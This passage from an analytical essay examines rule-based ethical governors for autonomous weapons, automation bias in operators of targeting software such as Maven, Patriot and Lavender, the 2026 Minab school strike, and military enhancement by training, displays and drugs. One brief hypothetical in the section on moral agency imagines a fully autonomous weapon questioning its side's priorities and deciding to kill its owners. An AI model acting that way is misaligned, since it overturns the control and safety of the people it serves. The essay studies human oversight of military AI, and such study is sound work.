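The governor can apply its rules correctly only if it has the right facts. Arkin and colleagues assume that a weapon can identify its targets accurately, but they admit that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expect machines to surpass people eventually, with better sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points.

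If the man beside the pickup truck is a farmer but the software reports with high certainty that he is an armed fighter, the drone will kill him even if every later check works perfectly. The rule about taking prisoners does not help if the software fails to recognise a surrender.

*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that sensors might show that something is human but little else. Image recognition has improved greatly since Sharkey wrote, but it still cannot show directly whether a person has given up fighting.

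Supporters reply that a machine can hold its fire when it is uncertain. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that Arkin's robots cannot fire until they have met strict requirements, unless a person overrides them. This is a good reply as long as the software detects when it is uncertain, but software can be wrong with high confidence, like the image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. Holding fire is also a design choice, and the same work concedes that another military could make firing the default.

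Even a careful military has to decide how much certainty to require before a drone fires. If the drone held its fire whenever an armed man might be a farmer, it would rarely fire near a town, and commanders who wanted to use it more would be tempted to require less certainty.

Language models would help with a different part of the problem, translating the laws of war into a form that machines can use, which Arkin counted among the "daunting problems" that remained. A model that can read rules in plain English and apply them to a described scene makes this much easier. But a written test question already includes facts that a drone would have to establish itself, such as whether a fighter has dropped his rifle or a bus is full of civilians. A model could therefore answer every question about the laws of war correctly and still attack the wrong person when used on a drone.

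With a language model, people would also lose the ability to inspect every rule and correct it before a mission, which is one of the design's main strengths. Arkin and colleagues kept machine learning that stores no explicit rules out of the ethical components for this reason.

More recently, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, turns to testing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds the research, and two of the team work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They propose running many simulated variants of a mission and combining the weapon's behaviour with ratings of the mission's difficulty and the weapon's design to produce a score. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal, 1 that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers that it exceeds that minimum. Letters would mark abilities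 that go beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra care to spare civilians or helping with hard choices like those involving child soldiers.

This is a better answer to doubters than the early demonstrations, which showed only that the logic ran. Before anyone deployed a weapon, testers could discover that it fails in one variant out of ten. But a simulation contains only the kinds of confusion its designers thought of. The example mission is once again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Arkin and colleagues describe the method but give no scores for any weapon.

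### Is following rules enough?

Bellaby argues that even if the software got its facts right, the weapon would not be a full moral agent. He distinguishes acting autonomously, or acting without supervision, from having autonomy, which requires being able to examine one's own principles and reject them. A soldier can refuse an order despite his training, but a machine that refuses an unlawful strike because its programmers designed it to is carrying out their decision.

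In Bellaby's view, machine learning does not change this. People still set the limits within which a weapon learns, and they remain responsible for what it does, even as its behaviour becomes harder for them to predict. Its decisions look like its own because learning lets it extrapolate to situations its designers never considered.

A weapon that follows rules cannot take responsibility for killing. A weapon with real autonomy might be able to, but it would be so unpredictable that nobody would want to use it. It could question every assumption, including the assumption that its own side's lives matter more than the enemy's, and it might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm.

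Arkin can accept most of this, because his case depends on how the weapon behaves, not on whether it understands what it is doing. If the governor blocks a strike on a farmer, the farmer benefits whether or not the machine knows why the strike was wrong. Arkin and colleagues also place responsibility on the people who design, deploy and command the weapon. Bellaby grants that a machine without autonomy could make ethically justified decisions. The two sides still disagree about whether it is fair to hold people responsible for decisions they could neither foresee nor control.

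The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to treating ethics as calculation at all. In her view, a moral question is one that a person has to struggle with and answer for, and a procedure that outputs "permissible" replaces it with a technical question. This objection clearly applies to the guilt score, which turns two deaths and a ruined building into 57.75 points.

A defender could answer that a soldier under fire may not reflect morally either, and that critics can at least inspect numbers and argue about them. That answer works well for rules such as the ban on attacking a working hospital, which loses little when an engineer turns it into a check against a map. It works less well for proportionality, where someone has to decide whether the people in the taxi may die so that the convoy can be destroyed. In Arkin's prototype, the programmers made that decision when they filled in the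 table of permitted harm, before the drone had found the convoy or the taxi.

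## Why do ordinary operators lose control?

The human-centred proposal leaves the decision to fire with a person, so it depends on how well that person judges under working conditions. Operators often have too little time and too much to look at. Their attention fades, they trust the software more than they should, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

### A time budget

Suppose the pilot near the town now supervises five drones. Each nominates a target every two minutes, and she needs 30 seconds to review one. These numbers are invented, but they show how the workload builds up. Together the drones nominate two and a half targets a minute, so every minute brings:

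2.5 × 30 = 75 seconds of work

The operator falls behind by half a target a minute. After 20 minutes, ten targets are waiting, and she will reach the newest one five minutes after the drone nominated it. By then a man who was holding a rifle may have dropped it, or a bus may have stopped next to him.

The operator can catch up by cutting each review to 24 seconds, provided she never looks away or speaks to her commander. She can review four out of every five targets properly and leave the fifth unreviewed. Or she can let the queue grow and make decisions from old pictures.

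If the drones need her order to fire, they do not attack the targets she doesn't get to review. Some enemies then escape, and her superiors will press her to approve attacks faster. If the drones fire unless she stops them, one target in five gets no human review.

Difficult cases make the problem worse. She might need three minutes to assess the man beside the pickup truck, because she would have to go back over the last ten minutes of video. If one target in ten is like him, the average review takes 45 seconds and each minute adds 112.5 seconds of work. The easiest way for her to save time is to spend only 30 seconds on him, as she would on a tank in an open field.

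With three drones, she would have 45 seconds of work a minute and 15 seconds to spare. That solves the problem without enhancing anyone, but it gives up part of the benefit of having one pilot control many drones.

Armed forces have been moving in the other direction. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had over two thousand support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Much of the saving may come from finding and passing on information, which takes time but little judgement. Still, twenty people cannot read as much as two thousand, so they depend on what the software shows them.

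### Fading attention and lost skills

Operators can also have too little to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Someone who supervises a reliable automatic weapon has much the same job. The pilot may watch an empty road for six hours and then have 75 seconds of work to do in each minute.

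People also get worse at tasks that software does for them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. Losing skill would matter a great deal to a drone pilot, because an enemy who jams the link or fools the software can force her to work without the software's help.

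The philosopher Shannon Vallor has applied the same idea to ethics, using the term "moral deskilling". She argues that moral judgement is partly a skill people acquire through practice. An officer who has weighed many difficult strikes notices things that a beginner misses. If software does the weighing and officers only confirm the result, they get less practice, and so do the people they later train.

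The possibility of moral deskilling is awkward for the human-centred proposal, because a military might keep the pilot in the loop for her moral judgement and then give her a job that weakens it. The evidence for moral deskilling is much weaker than the evidence for other kinds, though. A doctor's skill can be measured by counting the growths she finds, but there is no comparable measure of how well an officer judges whether a strike would be excessive. Software could even improve moral judgement if it took over routine searches and left officers more time for hard cases.

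### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. As Aviation Today (2000) describes it, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it performed better overall. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce and followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

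The computer still had some value. *Automation* describes a similar comparison in which an aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, so careful pilots may just be the kind of people who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. After a bad strike, an operator could honestly say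 she had seen confirming evidence when there was none.

More recent experiments deal with military targets. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden, and participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

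How often participants changed their answer after advice from an AI varied with their background in the technology. Those who knew least changed it about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while more knowledge teaches them what AI gets wrong. But the AI was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The figures measure how much people relied on the AI, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

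In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

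Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrusted the AI more often than they overtrusted it. The 45% figure may overstate distrust. The number of trials they analysed is close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they may have counted all of those rounds, including ones where people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

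The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem through training, but the experiment does not show that training caused it. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, when they got 77% correct against the public's 52%. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were judging pictures of aircraft in a twelve-minute survey, with no lives at stake, and the design could not measure omission errors.

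Improving the software does not remove the problem. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten in 100 recommendations are wrong and the pilot catches half of the errors, so five get through. Engineers then improve the software so that only two in 100 are wrong, but the pilot now trusts it so much that she catches just one error in ten. On average, 1.8 errors get through. Civilians are safer, but the pilot contributes almost nothing to their safety, and a supporter of the technocratic proposal could reasonably question whether she is needed.

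The software may fail in a new way, and an operator might notice. But operators can also make things worse by rejecting good information. Kahn and colleagues point out that when a US Navy ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew disregarded it under extreme stress.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, first a British Tornado with a crew of two and then a US Navy F/A-18 with one pilot. All three men died. In both cases, the Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

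Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures. The tracking system and the system meant to recognise friendly aircraft from their radio signals both made errors. Established practice also favoured the automatic settings, so crews needed a reason to depart from them.

It is less clear how far automation bias explains what the crews did. A crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time, and they could die if they wait. They may also have had little evidence against the software's classification. If they had none, a more sceptical operator would have faced the same choice, and the remedy would have been better information.

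### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used a system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. A person who reviews its recommendations faces much the same difficulty as the drone pilot, although Lavender is not an autonomous weapon system because it does not fire weapons.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations from six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the outlets, officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. About 18 of them would be misidentified, and the officer would be unlikely to catch these errors.

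The Israeli army rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that its information systems are tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They cite a Washington Post article from December 2024 and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote, without examining the dispute in detail. Both accounts could be partly true, since practice may have varied between units and over time.

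The disagreement affects whether enhancing operators would help. Haste was at least part of the problem if reviewers had only 20 seconds. But if commanders decided to accept uncertain identifications, a careful reviewer could apply the rules exactly and still approve many attacks on civilians.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, most of them children. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen in advance, so no autonomous weapon chose the school.

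Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the results of the Pentagon's investigation. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, had received the results of an independent inquiry in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process.

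Accounts of the strike agree that the military relied on outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's September investigation of the strike. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems.

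The role of AI is disputed. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). But in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab, which they regarded as a common human one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. An AI that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake.

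AI has a larger role in later reports. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's findings, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Staff used Maven to cut hours of vetting to minutes so they could keep up with the pace of the first day. Some reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

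Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence.

The two accounts imply different failures. If staff assumed the target was sound because Maven had raised no warning, they made an omission error of the kind Skitka and her colleagues observed. If officials ignored warnings, they trusted the software too little or cared too much about speed. Both could have happened at different stages, and outsiders cannot know what happened until the Pentagon publishes its report.

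David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is plausible, but that person's approval would have added little protection if the file still described the school as part of a base. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks could catch similar mistakes, unless staff start treating the absence of a warning as proof that a target is lawful.

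On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Oliverio reports that they worried about AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. Critics applied the warning beyond autonomous weapons. The testimony does not establish what went wrong at Minab, but the time budget shows how a military could involve a person in every decision without giving anyone time to decide.

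### The person, the design and the organisation

Some of these causes are human limits. People read more slowly than computers, stop noticing rare events after a long watch, and tend to trust a machine that is usually right. The evidence for these limits is good, though most of it comes from students, pilots and survey participants rather than soldiers in combat. Enhancement addresses these limits more directly than it addresses the other causes.

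Engineers and managers create other problems through design. Even a more alert analyst in 2026 would not have seen the 2019 note about Minab, because it was in a separate system. The Patriot crews received a false classification of a friendly aircraft. A pilot can compare a label with the video only if the display shows her both.

Pressure from the organisation is harder to study in a laboratory, but it appears in all three cases. Commanders decide how many targets to attack in a day, how many people will check them and how much uncertainty to accept. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for steps such as mapping civilians' locations in real time. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg found that Central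 Command had cut its own civilian-harm team from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a longer series of American targeting mistakes. A strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another strike there killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children. These cases support her view that the institution needs to change. AI can still add to the harm, because software that lets the same institution attack more targets a day also gives it more chances to repeat its mistakes.

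An organisation can also cancel the benefit of an enhancement by giving the operator more work. Suppose training or a better display lets the pilot review a target in 24 seconds instead of 30 with no loss of quality. That is just fast enough for her to keep up with her five drones. If her commander then gives her a sixth, she has 72 seconds of work every minute and falls behind again, whereas an ordinary pilot with four drones would keep up.

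## What can training, better displays and drugs do for operators?

A commander who wants better decisions from a drone pilot can give her fewer drones or try to improve her abilities. *Soldier Enhancement*, an article on the Australian Army's research site, calls those who want to improve soldiers a "rival school of thought" to those who want to replace them with robots. In *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) reason that people will probably always fight in wars, but that hunger, fatigue, fear and anger make them one of the weakest links. Training "can do only so much" about this, so they also look to drugs and devices.

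Writers usually distinguish enhancement from ordinary care. *Soldier Enhancement* defines enhancement as a medical or biological intervention that improves performance beyond what health requires. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, excludes sleep and good food from enhancement, although military researchers have found that both help people notice threats and make decisions. *Sola dosis facit venenum* uses "optimisation" for helping soldiers reach their biological maximum and "enhancement" for taking them past it.

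The line is hard to apply to a stimulant that only returns an exhausted pilot to her normal level. Goodley (2020), in *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military*, would allow drugs for this purpose, in life-or-death emergencies, and on exceptional missions of strategic importance. Goodley, a British Army officer, adds that armed forces should not use drugs to make up for poor planning. If the pilot is tired because her shifts are too long, her commander should shorten them first.

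The human-centred proposal uses methods from both sides of the line, including training and interfaces. For control over a weapon, the weakness a method corrects matters more than the side it falls on. A method might give the pilot more time, better information, a better understanding of the software or a clearer head for moral judgement, but few do more than one of these.

### Ethics training in Iraq

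The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, which Arkin cites as a reason to build ethical robots, also prompted the Army to try ethics training. By mid-2007 the Army still had no systematic programme, and a second survey found about as much misconduct as the first. An American general in Iraq then ordered training for every soldier in his division. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) measured the results in one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

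The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each leader showed clips from war films and led a discussion from a script. They used a village search in *Platoon* to discuss anger after an attack, and a scene from *Black Hawk Down* to discuss how to tell whether a child is a combatant. Leaders also told their soldiers how they expected them to act.

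In August 2007, before the training, 397 randomly selected soldiers from the brigade completed an anonymous survey. About three months after the training, 421 completed it. Both groups reported on a period of roughly three months.

| Soldiers who said they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
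| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These changes were statistically significant, except the drop in hitting and kicking. The changes were large for such a short course, but the study had no control group, and its figures depend on what soldiers were willing to admit. Their leaders had recently told them the right answers, so some may have learned what to say without changing their behavior.

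Warner and colleagues reply that soldiers' conduct generally got worse the longer they stayed in Iraq, so an improvement without training would have been surprising. They also note that the second group reported at least as much combat as the first. That comparison may be misleading, because the combat questions appear to cover the whole deployment, which had lasted about four months for the first group and eleven for the second. About half of each group had come under attack. If the second group took nearly three times as long to reach that level, its most recent months were probably quieter. Combat was the study's strongest predictor of misconduct, so quieter months might explain part of the drop, but they explain less well why so many more soldiers would report a comrade.

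The survey did not test whether soldiers got better at telling combatants from civilians. That is the drone pilot's difficulty, whereas a soldier who kicks a farmer usually knows he is a farmer. Training like this could make the pilot more willing to refuse a doubtful strike or report a colleague who approves everything, but it cannot help her see what the man beside the pickup truck is holding.

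A calm discussion also differs greatly from a decision under pressure. *Battlefield ethics training* argues for including ethical problems in stressful field exercises, because stress may lead soldiers to act wrongly. It acknowledges that the reverse could be true, and that soldiers may suffer stress because of what they did or saw. For drone crews, the equivalent would be a simulator with a full queue of targets, some mislabelled.

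### Displays that make the operator think

A better display can give operators information that training leaves out. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published an experiment with 30 flight instructors, who flew simulated approaches with software that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them what to do. All of them knew how reliable the software was overall, and half also saw its confidence level at each moment. That half had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to try a different response when their first did not work.

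A drone's display could do the same by marking the rifle label as 60% certain instead of drawing a solid red box. The pilot would then know which labels to check. But this only works if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If it labels a hoe as a rifle with 98% confidence, the pilot is more likely to believe the error because of the number.

Another design counters automation bias by having the operator commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's recommendations alone did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so military operators allowed to choose their own display might pick a less effective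 one.

Committing first also takes time. Suppose it adds ten seconds to each of the pilot's 30-second reviews. With three drones, which together nominate one and a half targets a minute, she would have:

1.5 × 40 = 60 seconds of work a minute

That takes up all her time, and with five drones she would have 100 seconds of work every minute. A commander who wants the benefit of this display must therefore assign fewer drones to each pilot or fewer targets to each drone.

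### Sensors that detect overload

Engineers could have the machine help the pilot when she is struggling, instead of making her faster. Sensors can estimate a person's mental workload from brain signals and other bodily measurements. In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell reported an experiment in which volunteers operated simulated drones while software estimated their workload. The volunteers performed better when the system helped them at moments of high workload than when it gave the same help at random times.

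Designers of the Tempest, a fighter jet that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, reportedly plan to put such sensors in the pilot's helmet. If the sensors showed that the pilot was overwhelmed or unconscious, "the AI could take over", according to a BBC report that Enemark quotes.

Whether the pilot keeps control depends on which tasks the AI takes over when she is overloaded. If it flies the drones and maintains their radio links, she has more time to study targets. If it starts approving targets, she no longer decides what to attack, just when the situation is hardest to judge. A safer design would send her targets more slowly or make the drones hold their fire until she catches up, although an enemy could then overload her on purpose to stop her drones from attacking.

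### Stimulants

Armed forces have far more experience with stimulants than with workload sensors. The Royal Air Force gave its crews Benzedrine, an amphetamine, during the Second World War, and American pilots took a related drug, dextroamphetamine, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. General Merrill McPeak, then head of the US Air Force, banned the pills in 1992. But they quietly returned, and ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* reported in 2002 that they were standard issue for combat pilots. Enemark writes that the Air Force has since replaced them with modafinil, which doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. In 2020, however, Goodley still described the US military as the only Western military that officially authorised amphetamines on operations.

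Dextroamphetamine and modafinil both keep tired people awake. Goodley cites a trial in which dextroamphetamine did not make people take more risks during long periods without sleep, and other research in which modafinil improved vigilance and mental performance. An expert committee that advised the US military preferred modafinil to caffeine. Drug regulators warn that modafinil can cause psychiatric symptoms and rare but severe skin reactions, so Goodley's statement that researchers have observed no clinically significant side effects is too generous.

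A drug that keeps an operator alert does not necessarily improve her judgement. In 1997 the Canadian defence researchers Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau reported a trial in which 41 military volunteers went without sleep for 64 hours and took modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo. The volunteers rated their confidence in their answers to test questions, and those on modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially in the first few hours after a dose. This was one small trial with a fairly high dose, but such overconfidence would be dangerous in a drone pilot, who could misread the picture while wide awake and be too sure of her decision.

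Drugs might still help judgement indirectly. Goodley cites research in which partial sleep loss impaired military officers' moral reasoning, so a drug that relieves tiredness may restore some of it. Researchers would have to test this directly, because faster reactions do not prove better moral reasoning. A useful trial would show tired operators a mix of lawful and unlawful targets, with and without the drug, and count how many of each they approved.

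Stimulants also cannot solve the problem of too many targets. If the pilot has 75 seconds of work in every minute, she will fall behind even if a pill keeps her as sharp in the tenth hour as in the first. Enemark adds that a drug takes time to work, so it is too late to take one once an emergency has begun.

### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, were flying back to Kuwait after a long patrol over Afghanistan. Near Kandahar they saw gunfire on the ground. It came from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, but Schmidt took it for enemy fire aimed at the aircraft. He declared self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four of the Canadians and injured eight.

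The two pilots had taken dextroamphetamine issued by the Air Force. When they faced manslaughter charges, their lawyers said that the Air Force routinely forced them to take the drug and that it might have impaired their judgement (Buncombe, 2003, *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'*). The Air Force said that pilots had used the pills on hundreds of missions without incident. According to Goodley, the dose was low, about as stimulating as several cups of coffee, and pilots had to try the drug on the ground first.

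Official inquiries explained the bombing without relying on the drug. Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry found that the gunfire did not threaten aircraft at the pilots' altitude. The board traced the error to Schmidt's initial misperception, which his expectations had encouraged, and to the hasty actions that followed. The pilots' squadron had also filtered out planning information that might have prevented the attack. Neither the F-16 pilots nor the crew of the radar aircraft controlling them knew that Tarnak Farm had a firing range.

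Schmidt also did not heed warnings. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, Umbach told him to make sure the people below were not "friendlies", and a controller told him to "stand by" and later to "hold fire". The Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges, but a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. Umbach also received a reprimand.

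Nobody can know whether Schmidt would have waited if he had not taken the pill. Fatigue, the drug and his own temperament could each have contributed, and hundreds of missions without a known accident do not rule out a small effect on judgement. The drug may have made him less dangerous than he would have been half asleep. But information about the firing range would have addressed the mistake directly, whether the pilot was tired or alert.

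### Electrical brain stimulation

Some researchers hope to get the benefits of a stimulant from a headset. The most common method passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp to make nerve cells in one part of the brain slightly more or less likely to fire. Unlike a brain–computer interface, the headset does not send commands to a machine. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, write that the US Navy reportedly tested a commercial headset on its SEAL commandos at five sites and saw better performance, including less harm from lost sleep. They give no figures from the tests.

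Trials of brain stimulation have had mixed results. In 2014 Lindsey McIntire and colleagues, working with the US Air Force, kept volunteers awake for 30 hours and found that stimulation prevented their vigilance from declining, with an effect that lasted longer than caffeine's. But when Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults in 2015, they found no reliable effect on thinking, though other researchers have disputed their methods. Stimulation may help a tired operator stay alert while watching a screen, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve decisions about whom to attack.

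### Moral enhancement and emotional detachment

Proposals for moral enhancement aim to improve judgement itself. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggests that a drug could weaken "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with moral reasoning or sympathy. *Soldier Enhancement* applies the idea to Haditha in Iraq, where American troops killed 24 civilians in 2005 after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades. Arkin sees freedom from such rage as one of the advantages of robots. A treatment that prevented it in soldiers could save lives while leaving the decision to use force to people.

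No available drug removes murderous rage without affecting anything else. Such emotions can also be useful. Douglas's own example is a bystander who may need some aggression to step in when one person attacks another in the street. *Soldier Enhancement* also cites the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who regards emotions as partly evaluations of what is happening. If she is right, a pilot who feels nothing when children appear on her screen has lost some of her ability to see why they matter. A drone pilot far from the fighting is also less likely to be in a rage than to be tired, rushed or bored, so she may not need a drug for rage.

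In *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, Wolfendale (2008) makes the strongest case against drugs that dull emotion. In her view, a morally responsible person must be able to understand reasons and act on them. Coffee changes people's moods without taking this ability away, so a drug is not objectionable just because it affects the mind. Her main example is propranolol, a heart drug that researchers have studied as a way to prevent traumatic memories. In one experiment, people who took it before hearing a disturbing story later remembered the details but had little emotional response to them. In another, it made people less aware of negative information in a gambling task. If emotions draw attention to what matters morally, a soldier on such a drug may miss reasons not to fire.

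Wolfendale's second concern is what happens after a killing. She borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel something a bystander would not, because he was driving. Wolfendale fears that a drug could leave a soldier feeling like the bystander. He would know he had killed someone, but the act would not seem to be his own, and he could not learn from it or come to terms with it.

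Wolfendale responds to the objection that victims care more about how soldiers behave than about how they feel. Armies sometimes give unlawful orders, she argues, and only a soldier who can reflect on an order is in a position to refuse it. A drug that made the pilot calm and obedient but unable to question a target would therefore remove the main advantage that the human-centred proposal claims she has over software.

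The argument is weaker against ordinary stimulants. Wolfendale acknowledges that some soldiers feel detached when they kill even without drugs, and the research on propranolol does not show that a low dose of dextroamphetamine has the same effect. She accepts better armour and improvements in strength and stamina, but wants researchers to test how drugs that act on the mind affect emotion and moral decisions before any military adopts them.

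### Can a soldier refuse?

An army can order soldiers to attend a class or use a new display. Drugs and brain stimulation are different, because doctors normally need a patient's free and informed consent, and a soldier may not be able to give it. A pilot who refuses a pill could lose her place on a mission or damage her career. Under the US Air Force's consent form for dextroamphetamine, taking the drug was voluntary, but a commander could declare a pilot who declined it unfit to fly.

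The pressure also comes from colleagues, since Goodley points out that if some members of a unit refuse, those who accept may have to take on extra risk and work. Secrecy makes informed consent even harder. During the 1991 Gulf War, Britain classified its vaccination programme against biological weapons to hide it from Iraq, and many soldiers had little idea what they were receiving. According to Wolfendale, the United States went further and made two protective drugs mandatory, although regulators still classed them as investigational.

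Some writers think compelling soldiers to accept enhancement can be justified. *Soldier Enhancement* notes that people who enlist already give up some medical rights, and that those most likely to commit atrocities are probably not especially likely to volunteer for moral enhancement. But protection from anthrax mainly benefits the soldier, whereas a drug that lets a pilot work a longer shift mainly benefits the commander, who could have brought in a second pilot.

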